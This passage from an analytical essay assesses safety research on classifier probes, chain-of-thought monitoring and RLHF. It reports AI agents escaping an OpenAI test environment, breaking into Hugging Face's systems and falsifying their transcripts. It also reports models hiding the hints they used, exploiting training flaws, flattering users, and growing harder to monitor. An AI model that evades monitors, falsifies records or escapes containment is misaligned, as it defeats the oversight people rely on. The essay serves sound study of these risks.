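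Anthropic arrived at a similar design in the same month. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check what users asked and what Claude answered, mainly to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The checks increased computation by 23.7% and the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first screen exchanges with a probe that reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes its answer. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

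A probe that judges an answer before it is complete is harder to train, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may begin identically even though only one turns harmful. If training weighted every token equally, it would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared beginning, even though that beginning is harmless. The Anthropic team instead weighted each token in proportion to e raised to the power of its score, with scores averaged over 16 tokens. A stretch that scores 3 then counts about 148 times as much as one that scores −2, so the probe can rate a harmless beginning as harmless with little penalty.

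The team compared four systems, and measured cost relative to its own version of the earlier design:

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attacks | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of question and answer | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
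| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Replacing the small classifier with a probe convincingly cut compute by a factor of eight, mainly because the probe uses almost no compute and passes on only about 5.5% of traffic. The gain in security is less certain. Hired attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe. At the earliest system's rate, they would have been expected to find between three and four, but if attempts were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the two-classifier system's rate, they would have been expected to find about two, so the result is almost no evidence that the probe improved security over that system.

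Tests on a fixed set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges give better evidence that probes help. The probe alone almost matched the Haiku classifier, and the two together beat either one. Their mistakes overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers, which suggests that activations contain information that a separate model reading the text tends to miss.

The figures for cost and refusals come from a month of "shadow deployment", which usually means a system scores real traffic without acting on it. The paper also states that the system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind states more clearly that its probes are in production, but Anthropic's system has at least reached a trial on a leading model.

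Both companies' papers cite Alain and Bengio on linear probes, and Google DeepMind's paper credits them with introducing the method. A study that followed papers for only five years would have missed this link, since these systems came almost a decade after the 2016 paper. The 2016 paper probably made only a modest difference, though. The probe's formula is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and Alain and Bengio discuss a 2011 study that tried a similar analysis of a network's layers. Somebody would very likely have applied the method to language models without the 2016 paper.

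The Anthropic paper mentions classifiers built from autoencoder features only as related work. Its first author, Hoagy Cunningham, was also a first author of the 2023 autoencoder paper. The safety purpose he and his colleagues stated in 2023 led him to do safety work, but with a tool other than autoencoders.

### The 2023 case against interpretability

Some of this was foreseeable. The head of what became DeepMind's pragmatic team had listed 20 reasons that people gave for expecting interpretability to reduce the risks of AI. In 2023, before the main autoencoder papers appeared, a critic within the AI safety community published a long argument against most of them.

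The critic's objections to the goal of complete understanding have held up best. The critic considered enumerative safety doomed, partly because nobody had a clear definition of a feature, and doubted that dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, would solve superposition. Reverse-engineering was already hard in toy cases. Researchers had refined their explanation of one two-layer model four times, and it still recovered only 86% of the model's performance. Later results on autoencoders support this pessimism, and the DeepMind team also thinks near-complete reverse-engineering remains far out of reach.

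The critic also argued that interpretability could not audit models for deception and that it would be easier to read the reasoning that models write out. Defenders replied that a model need not write its deception down, and that the alternatives might be even harder. Later results partly contradict the critic. Researchers have recovered goals planted in models, and OpenAI researchers used an autoencoder to study a version of GPT-4o that had learned to exploit flaws in its training tasks. The model showed no misalignment on their main test, but a feature linked to toxic characters had become more active. These results do not show that interpretability can reliably detect a model that is trying to hide something.

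Another commenter replied that safety evaluations would eventually need interpretability. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is close to what they had in mind, since looking only at the model's behaviour had given a misleading result of 0%.

The critic also complained that interpretability had no practical use in industry. It now has one if probes count as interpretability, but that is debatable because a probe can detect a harmful request without explaining how the model works. Some commenters drew this distinction in 2023. They expected little from trying to explain models neuron by neuron and more from broader methods that read or adjust a model's internal state, and so far they have been right. The DeepMind team doesn't regard its new programme as mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense.

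In a later review of the argument, the critic was more optimistic, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and the broader methods. The 2025 tests weakened the case for optimism about sparse autoencoders, but steering and probes strengthened it for the broader methods.

Part of the 2023 argument was that a tool that reveals how models work can do harm by helping people build more capable ones. The critic's example was a method for reading a model's provisional answer at an intermediate layer. Researchers had used a very similar method to make models run faster, but they hadn't cited the interpretability work, so they may have had the idea independently.

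The critic's most practical complaint was that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other safety work. Defenders answered that it was one of the few areas where beginners could be productive, and that breakthroughs often have unpredictable uses. Smith and colleagues later made a narrower version of this complaint, speculating that the field had put too much effort into autoencoders. They could compare autoencoders with probes on the same task, but nobody can compare a year of interpretability research as directly with a year of policy work, which the critic thought deserved more people.

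## Chain-of-thought reasoning and the claim of transparency

Chain-of-thought prompting came from an attempt to make language models better at multi-step problems, whereas sparse autoencoders and probes came from research on how models work. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. An influential 2022 paper on the technique also suggested, in one sentence, that this reasoning could help people understand the model. Four years later, OpenAI was reading its models' chains of thought to catch misbehaviour.

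### One sentence in a capability paper

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The usual way to prompt a model was to show it a few similar problems with their answers and then ask the new question. Prompted this way, a model answered that the cafeteria had 27 apples. The researchers, who worked at Google, then added the intermediate steps to the sample answers without changing the model. The model imitated the format, wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

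The largest model tested was PaLM, with 540 billion weights. Eight worked examples raised its score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 with extra training on such problems. Small models tended to write fluent but illogical reasoning, and some scored lower than before. One with 8 billion weights fell from 3.2% to 1.6%.

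"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" is plainly a capability paper. It lists transparency as one of four attractive properties of the method. A chain of thought, it says, provides "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", which suggests how the model might have reached an answer and helps people find where its reasoning went wrong. The paper adds that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remains an open question. An appendix is blunter about priorities, stating that the goal is to let models break problems into steps and that "interpretability is just a side effect".

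The claim of transparency is a slightly stronger safety motivation than a passing mention because it includes a specific use, debugging. It doesn't extend to using the chain of thought to catch a model misbehaving.

### What the 2022 experiments could show

Wei and colleagues did read the reasoning behind 50 correct answers from LaMDA, another Google model, and found it sound in all but one or two cases (the paper gives both figures). Of 50 wrong answers, 46% had nearly correct reasoning and 54% had serious errors. They also sorted 45 mistakes by a mid-sized version of PaLM into types and checked which of those mistakes the largest version no longer made, a small example of the debugging they had in mind.

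But these checks tested only whether the written steps made sense, not whether the model had used them to reach its answer. The solution to the apple problem would look the same if the model had arrived at 9 before writing the arithmetic.

The nearest thing to a test of the claim was an experiment on why the method worked. The researchers varied what LaMDA wrote and compared its scores on GSM8K:

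| What the model writes | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 6.5% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% |
| The answer, then the working | 6.1% |
| The working, then the answer | 14.3% |

Written reasoning improved performance only when it came before the answer, so some of the answers must have depended on it. This is evidence for the claim of transparency, although the paper used it to explain the gain in performance. Because the result is an average over many problems, it can't show whether any particular chain of thought includes everything that influenced the answer.

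The paper also gives a reason for doubt, since models were much more likely to reach the right answer through faulty reasoning on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. In the required NeurIPS checklist, the researchers noted that they did not suggest using chains of thought "in a factual manner or in any real-world scenario".

### Tests of faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Researchers cannot read that reasoning directly, so they introduce an influence whose effect they can measure, then check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

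In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added text favouring a particular answer to models' prompts. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that the added text shifted the models' answers significantly, but their chains of thought did not mention it. Suppose a model answers B to a history question, but switches to C when the user remarks that C looks right. If its chain of thought lists historical reasons for C and leaves out the user's remark, a reader will misunderstand why the model chose C.

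In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers put hints into questions and checked whether models that used a hint also mentioned it. Scoring such a test depends on comparing answers with and without the hint. If a hint changes a model's answer on 200 of 1,000 questions, and the chain of thought mentions the hint in 120 of those 200, the model's faithfulness score is 60%. The other 800 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them.

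Anthropic's paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* states its conclusion in its title. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* reports that in some tests, a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hint in the question while using the hint in its answer. Training a model to reason at length therefore didn't make its reasoning a complete account of what drove the answer.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a thought into the chain of thought itself, instructing the model to leave an expected name, such as Einstein, out of its answer. The stated reason was either mild or openly hostile to humans. The inserted thoughts affected the answers, but the models did not disclose this. The result supports part of the 2022 claim, since the written reasoning does influence the answer. It also means asking a model to explain itself is a poor substitute for reading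 its reasoning.

Hint tests may be too strict, though. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation can leave something out and still be accurate about the rest, so a low score on a hint test doesn't mean the chain of thought is made up.

### Why unfaithful reasoning can still help a monitor

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. It can be useful even when that reasoning is an incomplete explanation of what the model does. Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests, and the agent writes in its reasoning that the tests are hard to pass and that it will delete them. If a comment in the code prompted this plan and the agent never mentions the comment, its reasoning is not entirely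 faithful, but the monitor can still catch the plan.

A chain of thought might also reflect the model's computation perfectly but be written in a private shorthand that no monitor can read. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore treats faithfulness as a separate matter and measures legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning contains everything the model needed to reach its answer).

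*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why a model's chain of thought might contain the reasoning a monitor needs to see. Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it. The paper does not treat this tendency as robust, because a model might learn to suppress it.

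This second reason depends on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. As a Transformer processes text, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. A calculation with 1,000 steps, where each step needs the previous result, would take at least ten passes through the layers, and the model would have to carry its results between passes in the text.

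A plan that requires long reasoning should therefore leave a written trace. Korbak and colleagues don't claim that the trace will always be incriminating. The written part may look harmless while the rest of the reasoning stays hidden, and some dangerous actions may require little reasoning.

This helps to explain the poor results on hint tests, because a model doesn't need to do any working to follow a hint that simply names the answer. In a later experiment, researchers disguised the hint as a problem in modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), so that models had to calculate before they could use it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeats this on eleven models and adds four other kinds of puzzle, including multiplication of large numbers, at three levels of difficulty. It finds that the reasoning stayed monitorable when using the hint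 took computation, and that models tended to write out the decoding even when they could have done it silently. But nobody had told the models to hide anything, so this tendency may not hold for a model trying to avoid detection.

### From experiments to a monitor in service

Korbak and colleagues cite experiments that OpenAI published earlier in 2025, which showed that models often state their intentions when they exploit a flaw in a training task, writing, for example, "Let's hack". A monitor that reads the reasoning can therefore catch misbehaviour more effectively than one that sees only actions. The experiments also suggested that if developers punish a model during training for what it writes in its chain of thought, it may learn to leave out the incriminating thoughts and keep misbehaving.

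The position paper by Korbak and colleagues has 41 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. They recommend that developers create tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to deploy it. Two of the 41, Julian Michael and Ethan Perez, had found chains of thought unfaithful in a 2023 test with Turpin. That finding is consistent with the position paper, in which Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are incomplete and recommend monitoring them only in addition to other safety methods.

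Five months later, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 tests covering 24 environments. In some, the researchers plant an influence, as Turpin had done, and check whether a monitor can detect it. In others, they use problems with only a few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took. In a third kind, they check whether the monitor can predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

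The main score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of real cases that the monitor flags) × (share of other cases that it leaves alone)

A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and correctly clears 80% of the others scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but clears none of the others, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Watching actions is the obvious simpler alternative, so this comparison counts as the third step of follow-up, although OpenAI had an interest in the method it was testing. Monitorability was very low on one test about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

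Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at length could roughly match a larger model reasoning briefly while being easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computing power a "monitorability tax".

Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data in April 2026 (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), and other developers have begun to use it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with GLM-5.3-Flash on these tests and reports that the two had similar results on the problems with few solutions. For tests with a planted influence, its researchers collected 30 responses with the influence and 30 without. They used one set of responses to select the questions and another to score them, because chance can make an influence look stronger than it is on the selected questions.

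OpenAI, meanwhile, had started using monitoring in practice. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes an OpenAI model that monitors AI agents as they work. It reportedly flagged everything employees had reported independently, along with other behaviour. This is encouraging but not a severe test, since employees are unlikely to notice an agent that is trying to avoid detection.

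By October 2026, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed several layers of monitoring for internal use. Activation probes come first. A model then reviews the agents' behaviour, followed by an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, and people handle the response. OpenAI evaluates the system by testing it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat it.

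In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, which refers to a "currently deployed CoT monitoring system" (CoT stands for chain of thought). According to OpenAI, this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running at the time. The report confirms that chain-of-thought monitoring is in use, but the claim about the alert is the company's own estimate.

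Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, also relied mainly on written reasoning afterwards, working from about 1,300 transcripts. They found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify or delete their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained small falsifications. They couldn't rule out having missed more skilful ones. Even if an agent's reasoning is honest when first written, a monitor needs a record that the agent can't edit.

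### Models that are harder to monitor

Reasoning may become less useful to monitors as models improve. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card for OpenAI's Astra, which reports that the model is harder to monitor than earlier models. Its chains of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. The post predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now relies on it for.

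OpenAI did at least publish the unwelcome result, as the position paper had asked developers to do. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among those who had asked.

OpenAI has become more pessimistic about monitoring models through their reasoning. In December 2025, after examining only two training runs, it found that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for good results, did not noticeably reduce monitorability at the scale then in use. Eleven months later, it concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent.

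The later study used two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what it writes in one. Better initial training and some design changes improved problem-solving without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. They show that models are becoming more able to hide their reasoning, though not that they will. This growing ability weakens the argument that serious misbehaviour has to leave a written trace.

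### How much credit the 2022 paper deserves

Chain-of-thought prompting went through all five steps of follow-up in about four years. Other researchers cited it, built monitors that read chains of thought, compared them with monitors that see only actions, and tested them on leading models. OpenAI has documented a monitor in use. The transparency claim has proved only partly true. People can often detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, but they can't assume that the reasoning is complete, and detection is getting harder with the newest models.

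Different people made the claim and did the safety work. None of the nine researchers on the 2022 paper is among the 41 on the position paper. Whether the nine deserve credit for the safety work depends largely on how much the 41 needed the 2022 paper.

There is a good case that it did. Monitors of this kind need models that write out useful reasoning, and Wei and colleagues gave developers a strong commercial reason to want such models by showing that written reasoning more than tripled PaLM's score on GSM8K. If readable reasoning had reduced accuracy, few companies would have adopted it for the sake of transparency. Korbak and colleagues cite the paper as one of three on chain of thought that raised hopes of understanding language models. The early success of written reasoning may also have drawn developers away from designs that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, though nobody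 can check what they would otherwise have built.

But other groups had already done similar work or were close to it. Wei and colleagues cite a 2017 paper that used written explanations to solve mathematics problems, and a 2021 paper in which models worked out the results of computer programs line by line. One of the other two papers that Korbak and colleagues credit also dates from 2021. Without the 2022 paper, somebody would probably have shown the benefits of written reasoning fairly soon, so the paper may have sped up the discovery by only a matter of months.

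The chains of thought that monitors now read also differ from those in the 2022 experiments. When a user prompts an ordinary chat model to think step by step, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. Developers train reasoning models mainly on whether the final result is good, which leaves more room for the reasoning to contain things the answer would not. According to Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's confidence that it could scale up this kind of training came from a project in mid-2023. Wei and colleagues had done no training, so much of what makes the reasoning useful to a monitor came from later work.

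Chain-of-thought reasoning lets people read a model's dangerous plans, but it has also made models better at reasoning, which helps them plan cyberattacks as well as solve mathematics problems. The most serious risks that Korbak and colleagues describe typically require advanced abilities. Whether the safety benefit outweighs the added risk depends partly on whether monitoring keeps working, which OpenAI's recent results make less likely.

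The experimental result therefore deserves some credit for chain-of-thought monitoring, along with the earlier work on written reasoning and the later work on training. The sentence about a window deserves very little, because nobody needed it to think of reading a model's plain-English text, and it gave no guidance on when to trust that text. Turpin and Anthropic's researchers found cases where the text couldn't be trusted, and later experiments identified the conditions under which a monitor could still use it.

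## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Some of the people who gave safety as a reason for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also adapted it to language models. By contrast, the people who first suggested that chains of thought could make models more transparent didn't go on to build chain-of-thought monitors. Developers now use RLHF or a similar method on almost every commercial model, but researchers still disagree about whether it has made AI safer.

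### How the method works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high reward, a number that measures how well it did. Somebody normally has to write a formula for the reward, which is easy for a game with a score, but nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the formula with a second model that learns from people's choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the version that developers later applied to language models.

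Reinforcement learning from human feedback begins with a language model writing two answers to the same request and a paid worker picking the better one. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found comparisons much easier to give consistently.

Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*, so that the scores predict the workers' choices. For answers A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

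P(A preferred to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

where σ is the function that turns a probe's total into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The formula gives 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. If the worker does pick A, training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the worker picks B, training pushes the scores the other way, and almost three times as hard, because the prediction was further off. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%. Chess ratings use the same idea to predict who will win a game.

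In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates what people want, and hard training against it can produce answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

reward = *r* − β ln(*p*_new / *p*_original)

Here *p*_new and *p*_original are the probabilities that the model in training and the original model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.5. A strange answer scores 3, but the new model is 100 times as likely to write it as the original was, so the penalty is 2.3, which leaves 0.7. A plainer answer scores 2 and has become only twice as likely, so the penalty is 0.35, which leaves 1.65, and training favours the plainer answer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon,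 Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's answers close to those the reward model was trained on, and it makes the model less likely to settle on a single style of answer.

### From a research agenda to a product

The safety motivation goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). One of its five problems is scalable oversight, which means supervising a system when careful human judgement takes too much time or effort to use often. In the paper's example, the designer of an office-cleaning robot wants an office that the user would be happy with after inspecting it for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training attempt. A quicker check, such as "no visible dirt", can reward the robot for hiding the mess.

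"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed training a model to predict time-consuming judgements from a small number of examples. It suggested trying this on Atari video games and then on tasks such as robot movement, with a person giving the rewards. It described a good solution as a possible strong first step towards scalable oversight that would probably also help reinforcement learning in general, regardless of its value for safety, so the idea's commercial potential was apparent from the start.

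A year later, Christiano and colleagues carried out much of this programme. In their introduction, they connect the difficulty of writing reward formulas to concerns about AI systems whose objectives don't match people's values, and also mention the wider range of tasks that reinforcement learning could take on. With 700 human comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were mixed, and on one game the system never learned to pass the first level. The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. In the main experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the system did.

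When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the system was trained to maximize that incomplete reward.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries by a small RLHF model to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. Summaries by a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries were preferred 43% of the time. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their scores by about five percentage points. The researchers explicitly gave safety as a motivation. An invented fact in a summary is easy to spot and does little damage,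 but they expected mistakes to become subtler and more dangerous as AI systems took on more important tasks.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate and then ranked its answers to train the reward model. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

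The results on safety were more mixed:

- On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the user's text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.
- InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when the instructions asked for respectful language. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when users asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.
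- Two tests of social bias showed no improvement.

The toxicity result follows from how Ouyang and colleagues trained the model. They had contractors prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. They describe the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation.

Paul Christiano worked on all four papers, which makes the record unusually easy to trace. Researchers completed every step of follow-up by turning a proposal into a method, comparing the method with imitation of human examples, trying it on a leading model and putting it into a product.

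### How developers use it now

The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. A method is easy to adopt when it takes little computing power and customers notice the results at once. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that by mid-2023 the technique was a key part of training GPT-4, Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

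Google DeepMind came to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) through Sparrow, a chatbot its researchers presented as work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history by a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes Sparrow as important for the later development of Gemini. It quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who had expected the approach to fail because it seemed too easy, but concluded: "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

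Developers have since changed most parts of the method. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced much of the human feedback with feedback from a model that judges answers against written principles. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the human comparisons but trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model. For reasoning models, developers added a further stage that mainly rewards correct results, such as a program that passes its tests. Human feedback is therefore only one of several sources of reward in training current models.

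Research on the method has grown just as quickly. On arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, a keyword search for RLHF, reward models, DPO and preference optimisation found 25 papers from 2021, 275 from 2023 and 1,777 from 2025. One interpretation is that RLHF stopped being a safety topic because it had become ordinary engineering.

The count supports only part of that. It shows a 71-fold increase in papers that use certain words, but some of those words are new. None of them appear in the title or abstract of the 2017 paper, so the count probably misses some early work and exaggerates the growth. The field was also expanding. A similar search for AI safety papers in general found an increase from 351 to 3,813 over the same period, or about 11-fold. RLHF still grew much faster, but the count doesn't separate papers that improve the method from papers that criticise it or simply use it.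 It also doesn't show how many of the 1,777 papers give safety as a reason, and that number is needed to tell whether the topic had left safety research. Evidence that developers use the method has to come from their own documents, because the count measures only publications.

### The case that it helped

The simplest argument for RLHF is that models trained with it do more of what people ask and make up less information. GPT-3 often continued a question with more questions, because it had learned to predict web pages. Getting a system to do what its user intends is a modest version of the alignment problem, and Ouyang and colleagues made measurable progress on it in a commercial model.

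Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defends the work on different grounds. He never thought RLHF would be enough, since people can't always judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, and a system might behave well only until it had a chance to misbehave. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong if it worked. He wanted to get the simple version working so that people could study its failures and build better methods on it, such as debate (AI systems argue in front of a human judge) and amplification (people use AI assistants to evaluate harder work).

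By this standard, the success of RLHF depends on what came after it. In the discussion under his post, Christiano concedes that the argument he finds most compelling against the work's impact is that most of the follow-up methods didn't work that well with GPT-3. Starting early is worth less if the next stage has to wait for better models anyway. Ngo is harsher and writes that, to a first approximation, the promised next stage never came. In his account, Anthropic handed more and more of the judging to AI systems instead of developing principled ways for people to check them.

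### The case that it did harm

Critics also argue that RLHF made AI profitable sooner and so shortened the time available for safety research. Their main example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later. In the comments on Christiano's post, one critic attributed most of that success to RLHF and guessed that ChatGPT had caused the equivalent of $10 billion in extra investment in AI capabilities.

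Christiano replied that the free chat interface mattered more, and that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Ngo disputes this by pointing to the small InstructGPT model that beat GPT-3. He describes that GPT-3 as already trained on human examples, but the GPT-3 in Ouyang and colleagues' result had no such training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of imitation.

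A better figure from the same paper is that InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons with a baseline that had only imitated the contractors' examples. This is a clear advantage but not a fair test of the two methods, because InstructGPT had learned from both the examples and the rankings. The figure also measures only what the contractors preferred. The baseline was the least toxic model in the study, possibly because its answers were often short or broken.

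The critic also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot to show what a chatbot is like without RLHF. The chatbot called itself Sydney and became notorious in early 2023 for hostile replies. But the claim that Microsoft had left out RLHF was based on an outsider's guess, and one erratic product can't show that imitation would always fail.

The two sides disagreed less about the size of the effect than about its cause. After the critic explained that total AI investment in 2023 might be $200 billion to $500 billion, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT could have increased it by 2% to 5%. He estimated that very advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. The critic expected a larger effect because the extra money would go to companies aiming directly at such systems. These are two people's guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, not the share due to RLHF.

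Christiano also argued that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. A commenter objected that this argument removes the benefits along with the harms, so developing RLHF for the sake of safety would have achieved nothing. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and in a different way still matters. That is right, but it applies to the harms as well as the benefits, since an early start gave safety researchers more time with the method and companies more time to sell it. It is also hard to say who the other people would have been. Christiano's example was John Schulman, whose team he credited with ChatGPT, but Schulman had himself worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

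Casper and colleagues examine RLHF as a method rather than its commercial effects. They separate problems that better practice could reduce, such as careless or unrepresentative raters, from problems that RLHF can't fully solve, two of which bear directly on safety.

People can't judge difficult work reliably. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time. A reward model trained on such judgements will reward some answers with serious errors.

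RLHF trains models to get people's approval, and people can be misled into giving it when it isn't deserved. In one example, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and it learned to place itself in the evaluators' line of sight so that it looked as though it was reaching for the object. Language models can similarly win approval by sounding confident or agreeing with the user's opinions. Casper and colleagues note that models flatter users even without RLHF. They conclude that RLHF hasn't solved the problem and can make it worse in some cases, but that how much it contributes is unclear.

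They add that RLHF hasn't made models robust to jailbreaks. This supports the complaint that the safeguards are shallow, though a shallow safeguard can still stop people who don't try to get around it.

### The line between alignment and capabilities

Ngo mainly argues that people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic used the label of alignment for projects that made models more capable and more useful, until the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. He writes that little in the RLHF papers differs from what a far-sighted researcher interested only in capabilities would have done. WebGPT, a model that could search the web, also had a safety justification, which was that looking things up would make models more honest. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code.

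Ngo's criticism goes beyond safetywashing, because many of the people he criticises did care about safety. He counts his own move to OpenAI as an example of prestige distorting his reasoning. He thinks arguments about indirect effects are too easy to bend towards a desired conclusion. For instance, some people defended faster progress now by arguing that it would use up easy gains and make later progress less sudden, but an argument of that form can justify speeding up almost anything.

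Outsiders can't check much of his evidence, which consists of his recollections and his judgements about other people's motives. He also doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. His observation about the papers is easier to assess, and it seems largely correct. A method that makes models do what customers want is useful to a company whatever its researchers believe. But that was also true of the 2016 proposal, which openly predicted benefits unrelated to safety, and the fact that a method has two uses doesn't show that either was a pretext.

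Christiano rejects the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and would judge each project by whether it addresses an important failure. The two men disagree more about the past than about this rule.

### Deployment and purpose

Since RLHF is in almost every commercial model, a study that counted only deployments would record it as a complete success. The papers had different purposes, however, and the method served some of them much better than others:

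| Safety purpose | How far RLHF has served it |
|---|---|
| Make scarce human judgement go further (Amodei and colleagues) | Largely, where people can recognise good results |
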